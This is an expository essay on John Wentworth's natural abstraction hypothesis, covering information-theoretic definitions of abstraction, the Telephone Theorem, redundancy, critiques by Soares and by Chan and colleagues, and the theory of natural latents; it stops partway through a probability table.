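# Natural abstractions: can an agent's concepts be independent of the question asked?

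## What an abstraction is and how it depends on a question

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. Examples include a street map, the temperature of a gas and the circuit diagram of a computer. We need such summaries to think about the world, because even a cup of water has more detail than a brain or a machine can store. It is less clear where good abstractions come from. Perhaps the world itself fixes them, so that any capable mind that studied gases would eventually arrive at temperature. Or perhaps a summary is good only for a particular purpose, and a mind with other interests would keep other information. Philosophers have long debated a version of this question in terms of natural kinds, which are categories that follow real divisions in nature rather than human convention. The debate has come up again in artificial intelligence research,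 where people want to know whether a machine's concepts match their own.

An abstraction is a function F from the full description of a system, X, to a shorter description, F(X). Several states of the system can share one F(X), and F discards whatever distinguishes those states.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), uses a street map of New York City as one example in his early essay *What is Abstraction?*. X is the physical city and F(X) is the map, which leaves out the width of the streets, the potholes, the water mains and the building facades. A visitor can work out from the map whether the Metropolitan Museum is less than a mile from the Hudson River, but not where the potholes are.

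We can describe a computer at several levels of abstraction. The lowest level is electrons moving through the chips. An engineer can ignore the electrons and track only the voltage at certain points, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a circuit of logic gates, in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1. At that level, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts are both 0. Little is lost, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, and the logical description then gives a false prediction.

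### Measuring what a summary keeps

Information theory provides a measure of how much each summary keeps, which we need in order to compare summaries. *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes (Scarlett, 2025), starts with the information in a single event. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a surprising event gives more bits than an expected one. The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), is the average of this quantity over the values X can take. It measures how uncertain someone is about X before looking. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a variable with eight equally likely values has 3.

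*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y after observing X. For example, if a friend reports a fair coin toss over a line that flips the message one time in ten, the message carries about 0.53 bits about the toss instead of a full bit.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, neither helps to predict the other. Two thermometers in one room rise and fall together, but if their errors are unrelated, anyone who knows the true temperature learns nothing about one reading from the other. The true temperature is also a *latent variable*, a quantity in someone's model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe.

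A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that predicts a given target as well as the full data do. For estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses can be ignored. The course notes *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* put this as "Know T, can forget X", where T is the summary and X is the data. They add that any one-to-one recoding of the data is trivially sufficient, since it loses nothing, so the interesting case is a summary much smaller than the data.

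None of these quantities depends on what the information is for. Scarlett deliberately leaves out importance because it is usually too subjective to quantify, so a bit about the next earthquake counts the same as a bit about a stranger's phone number. Counting bits therefore measures how much information a summary keeps, but someone still has to decide which bits are worth keeping.

### A good summary for a given question

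The usual way to decide is to name a question. Let Y be its answer and let T be a summary computed from X. Then T is good for the question if it predicts Y as well as the full system does:

P(Y | T) = P(Y | X), or, in bits, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

No processing of X can add information about Y (the *data processing inequality*), so T can contain at most as much information about Y as X does. X itself always reaches this limit, but the goal is to reach it with as few bits as possible.

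Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, give a simple recipe for the smallest such summary. Two states of X go in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every value of Y, and T is the name of the group. Splitting a group would use more bits without improving predictions of Y, while merging two groups would mix states that give different probabilities for Y. They note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already arrived at essentially the same construction while trying to explain what causation is. Because the groups depend on Y, changing Y will generally change the groups.

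Wentworth builds his definition in *What is Abstraction?* the same way, but with a set of questions, which he calls queries, instead of one. He starts from a detailed model of the system and keeps exactly the information relevant to the queries. For a gas near equilibrium, the detailed model contains every molecule, and the queries concern large-scale measurements such as pressure. The summary then needs little more than the temperature, volume and number of particles.

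Wentworth gave a more everyday example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet because it is solid, six numbers are enough to give its position. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. Wentworth agreed and allowed a few more numbers, since the summary now had to answer another question.

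Wentworth also saw a difficulty in his own definition, which he called "cheating". He chose the queries for the street map by looking at what the map was informative about, rather than starting with a list. If this is allowed, anything can count as an abstraction of anything. For example, ten bricks picked at random are a perfect summary of New York for questions about those ten bricks. Something outside the definition has to restrict the queries, and the dispute over natural abstractions is largely about what could do this.

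The definition also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information from a summary. A commenter on the essay asked whether an encrypted summary still counts as an abstraction, since it contains all the information but decrypting it would take an impractical amount of computation. Wentworth answered that he had in effect assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version for limited reasoners to exclude encrypted summaries. Entropy and mutual information also assume unlimited computing power.

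### The information bottleneck

Perfect prediction is often more than anybody needs, and a shorter summary that predicts nearly as well may be the better bargain. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Their starting point was that nobody can properly pose the problem of extracting a relevant summary without first defining relevance. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate distortion theory, requires the user to supply a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is. Tishby and colleagues objected that an arbitrary distortion function amounts to an arbitrary selection of features, and that for something like speech nobody knows the correct one. So they put a second variable, Y, in its place, and required the summary to be informative about Y. The user then chooses the probabilities with which each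 state x receives each codeword t of the summary T, so as to

minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the system X, which should be small. The second contains the number of bits that T provides about Y, which should be large. When β is positive, one more bit about X is worth keeping if it adds at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0 the best summary lumps every state together, and as β grows the summary gets finer.

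Y is the question, and the same recording of someone speaking needs different summaries for different choices of Y. If Y is the words, a transcript is enough, and its entropy is orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave. If Y is the speaker's identity, the transcript is a poor summary because it leaves out the sound of the voice.

The solution that Tishby and colleagues derived makes the dependence explicit:

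p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A state x tends to receive the codeword whose predictions about Y are most like its own, and no other feature of x has any influence. Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived this measure of error from the optimisation and did not assume it. The user therefore no longer has to pick an arbitrary distortion function, but has to choose Y instead. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that as β grows without limit, the method should produce the smallest summary that loses no information about Y. In that summary, two states share a codeword exactly when they give the same predictions about Y.

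For any finite β the method generally gives up some accuracy, and the user decides how much by choosing β. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this choice ad hoc, acceptable or not depending on the goal. The result therefore depends on the user's interests through both the question and how much accuracy the user chooses to keep.

### Three bits and every possible question

As a toy example, let X consist of three fair, independent bits, a, b and c. X has eight equally likely states and an entropy of 3 bits.

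For the question "What is a?", the one-bit summary T = a is enough for a perfect answer, so b and c can be dropped. The bottleneck gives the same result when β is above 1. With T = a, both mutual informations equal 1, so the objective is 1 − β, compared with 0 for a summary that keeps nothing and 3 − β for one that keeps all of X. When β is below 1, keeping nothing is best. This illustrates the point in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) that information starts to pass through the bottleneck only as β rises.

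The question "Are a and b equal?" can also be answered with one bit, but a different one. This bit, e, is 1 if a and b match and 0 if they don't. Because b is a fair coin, the chance of a match is still one half after learning a, so I(a;e) = 0. Knowing a therefore answers "What is a?" perfectly but doesn't help answer "Are a and b equal?", and knowing e answers the second question but doesn't help with the first.

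Answering both questions requires two bits, a and e. Together these determine b, so they give the same information as a and b and leave out only c. Someone who also has to answer "What is c?" can leave nothing out.

It gets worse if every question counts. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning yes or no to eight states, and so 256 yes-or-no questions about X, two of which are trivial because their answer is the same in every state. The number of them that a person can settle for certain depends on the bits she has kept:

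| Bits kept | Entropy of the summary | Questions settled, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 4 |
| a and b | 2 | 16 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 256 |

Knowing two of the three bits is enough to answer only one in sixteen of the 256 questions. Even the mildest abstraction, which merges two of the eight states and keeps the other six separate, leaves half of the questions unanswered, because half of them have different answers in those two states.

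The same argument applies to any system, not only to three independent bits. For any two possible states, some question has a different answer in each, and a summary that merges the two states cannot be used to answer it. A summary that works for every question must therefore distinguish all states, which makes it a one-to-one recoding of X. So no abstraction is literally independent of all questions. Anyone who claims that some abstractions are natural must mean something weaker, and must say which questions count or why the world rules most of them out.

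A comment on *What is Abstraction?* gives an example of a question one would like to rule out. It calls a DNA sequence "ana" if its MD5 hash, a number that a standard scrambling procedure computes from it, is prime. The concept is definite, and a laboratory could test for it. It is also the concept that matters to an agent whose only goal is to make as many such sequences as possible. Wentworth granted that what one keeps in lossy compression depends on what one wants, but thought this less important than it looks, because writing DNA as a string of four letters is useful for a very wide variety of goals and the hash is useful for very few. That is a claim about the world and the goals that agents have in it, so it can't be settled with the example of three coin tosses.

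Whether concepts depend on the question matters in practice for AI. Suppose that a person and a model agree, over a thousand trials, on whether a and b are equal. The model may have stored both bits, as the person did, or only e, and its answers would be the same either way. But if it stored only e, it can only guess when asked for a. If concepts shift with the question in this way, agreement between a person and a model on one question is weak evidence that they will agree on the next. Wentworth told AXRP that if capable minds converge on the same concepts, researchers could expect to find representations of those concepts inside neural networks, given the right mathematics. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that if the environment determines abstractions, it should be easier to build an AI system that takes its own representation of human values as its target, though the piece calls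 this far from a sufficient plan for safety.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has good small summaries and that many different kinds of minds come to use the same ones. Critics argue, for example in the post *Abstractions are not Natural*, that every abstraction serves some purpose, so minds with different purposes need not share any. An intermediate position is that no summary is good for everything, but an abstraction is more natural if it helps answer a wider range of questions.

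## The view that the environment fixes the abstractions

A summary that answers every question about a system has to keep every detail, so anyone who believes in natural abstractions must explain why we can ignore most questions. Wentworth argues from physics that most of the detail in an object has no predictable effect on anything far away. Minds that want to predict or change distant things therefore have no use for that detail, whatever their other goals, and they all rely on the few facts whose effects do reach that far.

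Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that the world has good small summaries, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Any of the three could be false on its own. For example, AI systems might all converge on good small summaries that people don't use.

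In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) split convergence into narrower claims. One is that minds learn subsets of a single, fairly small set of abstractions. In their example of a rotating gear, one mind may track the gear's rotation speed and another its temperature or mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

They also separate the claim that this set is roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track only a mixture of rotation speed and temperature, such as speed squared times temperature. Changing the exponents slightly would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. If the set is discrete, minds use speed and temperature themselves and almost none of the mixtures.

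Finally, general-purpose minds may be able to learn everything in the set. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but learns it after a few examples. If the same holds for advanced AI systems, their concepts would not be fundamentally alien to people, although a larger mind might track more detail than a person can handle. It is still unclear which minds this applies to. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", and he counts neural network training as a kind of selection.

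Discreteness matters most in explaining how purpose affects concepts. Wentworth grants that an alien who observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. In his model, a mind's values influence which abstractions it picks from the set, but not what the set contains. Because the set is discrete, two minds that both have a concept close to "tree" have the same concept.

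One commenter doubted this and expected concepts to vary continuously with small changes in a mind's values, algorithms, training and senses. Wentworth replied with the example of data points that form six clusters, where different algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries. Some will find all six clusters and cruder ones will merge them into three or two, but there is no continuous range of results between six clusters and one. This reply is convincing if the world's contents are clustered like that, which is part of what supporters of the hypothesis have to show.

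The clusters can have fuzzy edges. When Filan asked on AXRP about whales, which people once counted as fish, Wentworth said that a whale is near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. It resembles a fish in body shape and a mammal in metabolism and genome.

Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence is how fast children learn words. There are 2 to the power of a million possible million-bit images, and a concept of "apple" has to sort them all into apples and non-apples. Learning to do this by brute force would take about that many labelled examples, but a baby needs one or two. So babies must start with a short list of candidate concepts, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions would explain the list. However, a bias built into human brains would also explain it, and a machine might not share that bias.

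### Why most details do not travel

The physical argument starts from locality. Nothing travels faster than light, so an object directly affects only its immediate surroundings, and its influence on distant things has to pass through everything in between. Noise disturbs that influence at each stage. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but the effects of each hair's movement are lost in the noise long before they reach the mouse.

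Chaos amplifies small uncertainties, which makes the loss much faster. Wentworth told AXRP that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about their directions. If errors double at every collision, an uncertainty of one nanometre grows to the width of a ball after about 26 collisions. If the balls bounce in a closed box without losing energy, the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, but anything else an observer knew about the balls' positions and velocities soon becomes useless. Physicists use the same quantities to describe a gas.

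Nate Soares, who had developed a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains why greater intelligence would not help much here. His example is predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. An observer who knows the exact starting state and has enough computing power to simulate the entire history can calculate the velocity exactly. An observer with substantially less information or computing power can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard spread of velocities that depends on the average energy per particle. Even a superintelligence would therefore have to use energy, or something equivalent, unless it could simulate the whole box.

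The argument covers action as well as prediction. An agent can change something far away only through influences that reach that far. Wentworth told AXRP that agents who want to make such changes would therefore care about the same abstractions. The argument doesn't cover an agent that cares only about the cubic centimetre around it, but he thinks such agents are less interesting to us.

Filan asked how a deterministic universe could lose information, since the later positions of the balls still depend on every detail of the earlier ones. Wentworth replied that the observer is part of the universe and has limited instruments. A person also contains far too few atoms to store the state of everything else. The details still exist, but an observer much smaller than the universe cannot access them. The environment therefore fixes the abstractions only if the observer is limited in this way, as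 every realistic mind is.

More information also survives over a distance than a mind can use. Starlight crosses many light years with its information almost intact, and one commenter pointed out that every pixel he sees counts as information from a distance, while his model of the world contains much less. The information that survives is therefore an upper bound on useful abstractions, and a mind may still have to choose from that information.

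### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth expressed the argument mathematically in a result he named after the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. If a toaster is surrounded by thin shells of air, its heat can affect a distant thermometer only by passing through every shell in turn. Each shell is a *Markov blanket*, a boundary through which all interaction between the inside and the outside must pass.

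Let X₀ be the state of the toaster and X₁, X₂ and so on the states of the successive shells. They form a *Markov chain*, which means that each state depends on the earlier ones only through the state just before it. Now let fₙ(Xₙ) be the probabilities that someone who knows shell n would assign to the possible states of the toaster. This is a sufficient statistic, since it contains everything that shell n reveals about the toaster. According to the Telephone Theorem, these probabilities settle down as n grows:

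fₙ(Xₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁), with an error that goes to zero.

In the long run, then, the chain either conserves a piece of information or loses it completely.

The proof uses the mutual information I(X₀;Xₙ), the number of bits that shell n provides about the toaster. By the data processing inequality, this number can never rise along the chain. It also cannot go below zero. A sequence that never rises and has a lower limit must converge, so far enough out, the drop from shell n to any later shell n + k becomes as small as one likes. For a Markov chain this drop equals

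I(X₀;Xₙ) − I(X₀;Xₙ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₙ | Xₙ₊ₖ),

which is what shell n could still add for someone who already knows shell n + k. Once this is almost zero, the two shells support almost the same predictions about the toaster.

A small example is a state made of two fair, independent bits, u and v. Each step copies u exactly but flips v with probability 0.1.

| Steps | Chance that v has its original value | Bits kept about the original state |
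|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 1.0001 |

In the limit, only u remains. The original state has four possible values, which allow fourteen yes-or-no questions whose answer depends on the state. Someone far down the chain can settle only two of them for certain, "Is u 1?" and "Is u 0?", though the other twelve are still meaningful. The environment could narrow down the questions in this way without anyone choosing a purpose.

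The example also shows why the conserved quantities are only approximate at any finite distance. After ten steps an observer gives v about a 55% chance of having its original value, and after eleven steps about 54%. Successive probabilities get closer but are never equal. Chan and colleagues warn in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that readers of short summaries easily miss this and conclude that only exact copying can carry information.

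Wentworth gave an example in which nothing is copied exactly. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. She cuts two new pieces to match each of those, throws the old ones away, and keeps repeating this. Every cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Along any single line of copies, the length drifts further and further from the original. But the number of pieces doubles each round, so each round's new errors cancel out more fully in the average. After n rounds, the average typically differs from the original length by σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. The information about the original length survives because many pieces carry it.

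### Redundant information

To apply the Telephone Theorem, someone has to choose the shells, and different choices can give different abstractions. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Shells drawn outward in one direction preserve the cartoon, and shells drawn in the other preserve the heart rates. Wentworth agreed that the abstraction would depend on the direction.

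He therefore looked for a definition that does not mention distance, and settled on redundancy. Under this definition, natural abstractions are functions of information that one can obtain from many different parts of a system. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from a patch of about a hundred atoms anywhere on the gear, by measuring their average velocity around the axis and dividing by the distance to the axis. Any other patch gives nearly the same answer. But one can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a patch on the far side of the gear.

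Wentworth made this precise with *resampling*. The procedure starts with observables X₁, X₂, ..., Xₙ, such as the states of n patches. It erases one, draws a new value for it using the probabilities that the others imply, and repeats this many times, choosing an observable at random each time. The redundant information is whatever one can still infer about the original values from the final ones. When a patch of the gear is erased, one can still infer the rotation speed from the remaining patches, so the new patch will rotate at that speed too. The jitter of its individual atoms is different after each draw, so the original jitter is soon lost.

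Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. Lasting traces of the starting values are a nuisance to them, but Wentworth was interested in those traces.

A coin and a written record of how it landed show the difference between perfect and imperfect redundancy. If the record is always right, either one can be used to restore the other, and the result survives any number of rounds of restoration. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each restoration may introduce an error. Information about the original toss then decays like v in the earlier example, and almost none is left after a hundred rounds.

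Wentworth argued that this definition covers every choice of shells. A fact that persists far through any sequence of shells can be worked out from each distant shell separately, so erasing one shell leaves the fact intact in the others, and resampling preserves it. It would follow that, once someone knows all the redundant information, parts of the system that are far enough apart give no further information about each other. For example, someone who knows the gear's rotation speed learns nothing more about the jitter of one patch by observing a distant one. Chan and colleagues, who wrote the first full formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, found only rough proof sketches for these claims about redundancy.

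The definition also admits too much. If a system contains exactly two copies of every variable, all of its information, however trivial, counts as redundant. One could require more copies by erasing several variables at a time, but Chan and colleagues note in an appendix that there is not yet a principled way to choose how many.

Anything computed from redundant information is also redundant. The previous section's concept of a DNA sequence whose hash is prime is therefore redundant, since nearly every cell in an organism carries the sequence. So is the mixture of a gear's speed and temperature. Chan and colleagues accordingly claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, but that not every such function is a natural abstraction. The resampling definition needs a further criterion to pick out the discrete set.

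### The hoped-for link to a theorem in statistics

Even if these abstractions exist, computing them directly is intractable for a large system. Wentworth needed an efficient method before he could test the hypothesis, and he hoped to get one by proving that abstractions always take a simple mathematical form.

He started from the *Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem*, which is about repeated independent measurements of the same thing. For most distributions, a summary that loses nothing relevant has to grow with the number of measurements, but for some a fixed size is enough. If the errors follow a normal distribution, for example, the sample's mean and standard deviation suffice for ten measurements or ten million. According to the theorem, under certain technical conditions, this happens only for the *exponential family*, the distributions with the most entropy possible given fixed averages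 for certain quantities. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution is one of them, with average energy fixed.

Wentworth generalised the theorem from repeated measurements to networks of variables in which each interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary much smaller than the network is sufficient for estimating the model's parameters, then all but a few of the variables have exponential family distributions. He hoped to substitute redundant information for this summary. A program that searched for abstractions could then store a short list of quantities and their averages instead of arbitrary probability distributions. In 2022 he told AXRP that the generalisation implied using exponential family distributions for abstraction, and he later announced a proof of the connection to redundant information that he had hoped for.

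The proof was wrong, and Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he now saw an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. They formalised the generalised theorem and it still stands, but it is no longer clear that it has much to do with natural abstractions. This removes one of the main reasons to expect that researchers could compute natural abstractions efficiently and compare them with the concepts that minds really use, though it does not count directly against the claim that minds converge.

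### Infinite distances and finite gears

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, but the concepts people care about are useful at finite distances. Chan and colleagues point out that the gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, although noise wipes out all information about the gear before it reaches another galaxy. If only information that survives at infinite distance counted as an abstraction, the rotation speed would not qualify.

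Suppose we change the two-bit example so that each step still flips v with probability 0.1 but also flips u with probability one in a million. About one bit of information about the original state is left after twenty steps, and 0.99 bits after a thousand. After a million steps, only about 0.01 bits are left, and in the limit there are none. The abstraction u is useful during the long period in which the total hardly changes, but the theorem describes only the limit.

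A theory of everyday concepts would have to show that real systems have such plateaus. Information might instead decrease smoothly, the way a picture loses detail as one walks away from it. Then there would be no natural level of detail to keep, and the choice would depend on how far away the observer is and what she wants to know.

Resampling has a similar problem. Wentworth considered N independent measurements of a stick's length, each with standard deviation σ. After T rounds of resampling, their average drifts by about σ√(2T/N). With a million measurements, the drift is about 0.014σ after a hundred rounds, but about 14σ after a hundred million rounds, and the original length is lost. For any finite number of measurements, enough resampling erases everything. The theorem avoids this by letting the number of variables go to infinity.

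This was the main complaint in Soares's sceptical review of Wentworth's work. When Soares found a counterexample to one version of the redundancy theorem, Wentworth explained that the theorem required infinitely many variables. Soares then constructed an infinite system in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems. The theorem therefore did not hold even approximately for large finite systems, and he objected that "There are only finitely many windows!" He liked the research direction and thought someone could probably repair the theorem, but he found the results oversold.

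The theorem also doesn't show that summaries are small, which is what abstractability requires. If the two-bit system also copied v exactly, both bits would survive forever and the theorem would still hold. It also holds for a system that copies every detail it contains. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, one that needs few numbers. Chan and colleagues call this false in their appendix.

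The evidence for small summaries is mostly empirical. Wentworth points out that science would hardly be possible without them. An experimenter who slides a sled down a slope can get repeatable speeds by controlling perhaps a dozen of the billions of variables that might have mattered. A commenter noted that this works less well in the social sciences, which may be a better guide to concepts like human values.

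Wentworth also generated random networks of variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise, and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Only about 3 to 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, captured how the regions varied together. His slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list the strengths of the separate patterns of correlation between distant sets of variables, and the strongest is about 5,000 times as strong as the next. These results support abstractability for such networks, but the networks can't be used to test human-compatibility because people have no everyday concepts for their parts.

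Other experiments gave mixed results. According to the appendix by Chan and colleagues, Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life and basically failed. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. Wentworth reported that a related calculation on a network that generates images worked quite well, but he had not written up either experiment.

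Wentworth conceded much of this. He fully agreed that the theory has to work at finite scales, and said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to them. He had once called abstractability "basically proven" for worlds with local physics, and now said he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that conserved quantities are few, but no longer thought this was true in general. He also accepted that his results, like his early definition of abstraction, ignore how a mind encodes information. But he did not accept that the results depend on an arbitrary choice of variables, because he thinks the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world.

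Soares expects that a definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many natural abstractions. The ones a mind uses would then depend on its architecture, training and objectives. This is compatible with Wentworth's claim that values only select from a fixed set. But the larger the set, the harder it is to predict a particular mind's concepts from it, and the more those concepts depend on the mind's purposes. The theorems don't establish how large the set is, and the direct evidence on whether different minds and networks learn the same features is mixed.

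Wentworth has since changed the mathematical basis of his work. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (2023) wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been his main basis for about a year and a half, and proposed a new theorem as a better foundation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead start from two agents who make the same predictions about the same observables, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of the other's.

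## When one agent's concept can be expressed in another's

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions while using different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and it threatens any claim that the world fixes our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which the difference is harmless because one agent's concept is a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the value of the second can work out the value of the first. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, their result doesn't require an infinite chain of shells, and it allows for small errors.

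Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. Each model also contains a latent variable that explains why X₁ and X₂ vary together, and Alice's latent variable may look nothing like Bob's.

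### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Any information the observables share must then pass through Λ. In the earlier example of two thermometers in one room, the true temperature is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation, because people normally build such models to explain how the observables interact.

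Real variables rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the definition also has an approximate form. Λ mediates to within ε bits if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and the one with independence built in is at most ε:

D[P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)] ≤ ε.

With two observables, this divergence equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that X₁ still provides about X₂ for someone who already knows Λ.

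*Redundancy* means that each observable alone is enough to work out Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the frame reveals the bicycle's colour. In the approximate form, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must both be at most ε, so someone who has seen either observable has almost no uncertainty left about Λ. The true temperature of the room doesn't meet this condition if the thermometers are poor, because one reading gives only a rough estimate.

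Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete state of both observables always mediates, since it leaves nothing to predict, and a constant is always redundant, since it can be known without observing anything. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, so it must contain enough information to mediate but not so much that it is no longer redundant.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

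The central theorem is that if M is any mediator and R is any redundant variable, then M determines R.

To see why, suppose that someone knows M but still thinks R could be either red or blue. R always equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so each of these could also be red or blue. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so there would be some chance that f₁(X₁) is red while f₂(X₂) is blue. That is impossible, because the two are always equal. So R has only one possible value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

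Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how probability distributions factorise. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a response to their paper, uses entropies instead, and an argument of that kind also covers the approximate case. Start by splitting the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M:

H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), because knowing M as well can only help. The term before it is at most the information that X₂ and R together give about X₁, for someone who knows M. That is I(X₁;X₂|M) plus whatever R adds once she also knows X₂, which cannot exceed H(R|X₂). Therefore

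H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

If the mediation error is ε₁ and each redundancy error is at most ε₂, then M determines R to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. The conclusion therefore nearly holds whenever the conditions nearly hold.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and can differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already derived the approximate versions of these properties, in which one variable "determines" another if little entropy remains in the second once the first is known.

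### The translation theorem

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, but she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. She knows only that he agrees with her about X₁ and X₂ and that his latent mediates between them.

If Alice's latent is natural, she has this guarantee. Her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers.

Only a natural latent guarantees Alice that her latent will be a function of Bob's. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition, and her latent already satisfied mediation, so it is natural. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* used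 the same argument earlier, with a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee covers every model Bob might have, so it doesn't depend on a particular question. The information bottleneck needs a target Y, but here Alice doesn't have to know what Bob wants to predict or why he built his model. His latent contains hers if it accounts for the relationship between X₁ and X₂.

A natural latent still depends partly on the question asked, because someone must choose which parts of the world to treat as the observables X₁ and X₂. An exact natural latent is the smallest summary of X₁ that predicts X₂ as well as all of X₁ does. X₂ is therefore the target of prediction, as Y was in the bottleneck, and X₁ is the target for summaries of X₂.

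Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific theories. A physicist whose theory correctly predicts two parts of the world could describe them with natural latents. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the two parts interact would then have to contain her concepts in some form. General relativity, for example, contains Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

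This result is about translation, so it is weaker than the claim that different minds use the same concepts. Bob's latent may determine temperature even if he never thinks about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many minds to use natural latents. A system that has to send its predictions through a channel with limited capacity would save space by using the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any one input would benefit from tracking redundant information. They present these as intuitions, and the theorems don't model how a mind learns.

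### A shared signal and a noisy copy

The simplest natural latent is a signal that appears in two places with unrelated noise. Let

X₁ = (s, n₁) and X₂ = (s, n₂),

where s, n₁ and n₂ are independent. Two copies of the same newspaper with different coffee stains have this form if the text is still legible. Anyone can read s from either copy, so it is redundant. Someone who knows s learns nothing about one copy's stains from the other's, so s also mediates.

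If Alice uses s, Bob can choose s together with n₁, or s together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. He can't leave s out, because without it he couldn't explain why the copies match.

When s, n₁ and n₂ are fair bits, the probabilities are as follows. The first digit of each label is s and the second is the noise.

| | X₂ = 00 | X₂ = 01 | X₂ = 10 | X₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
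| X₁ = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
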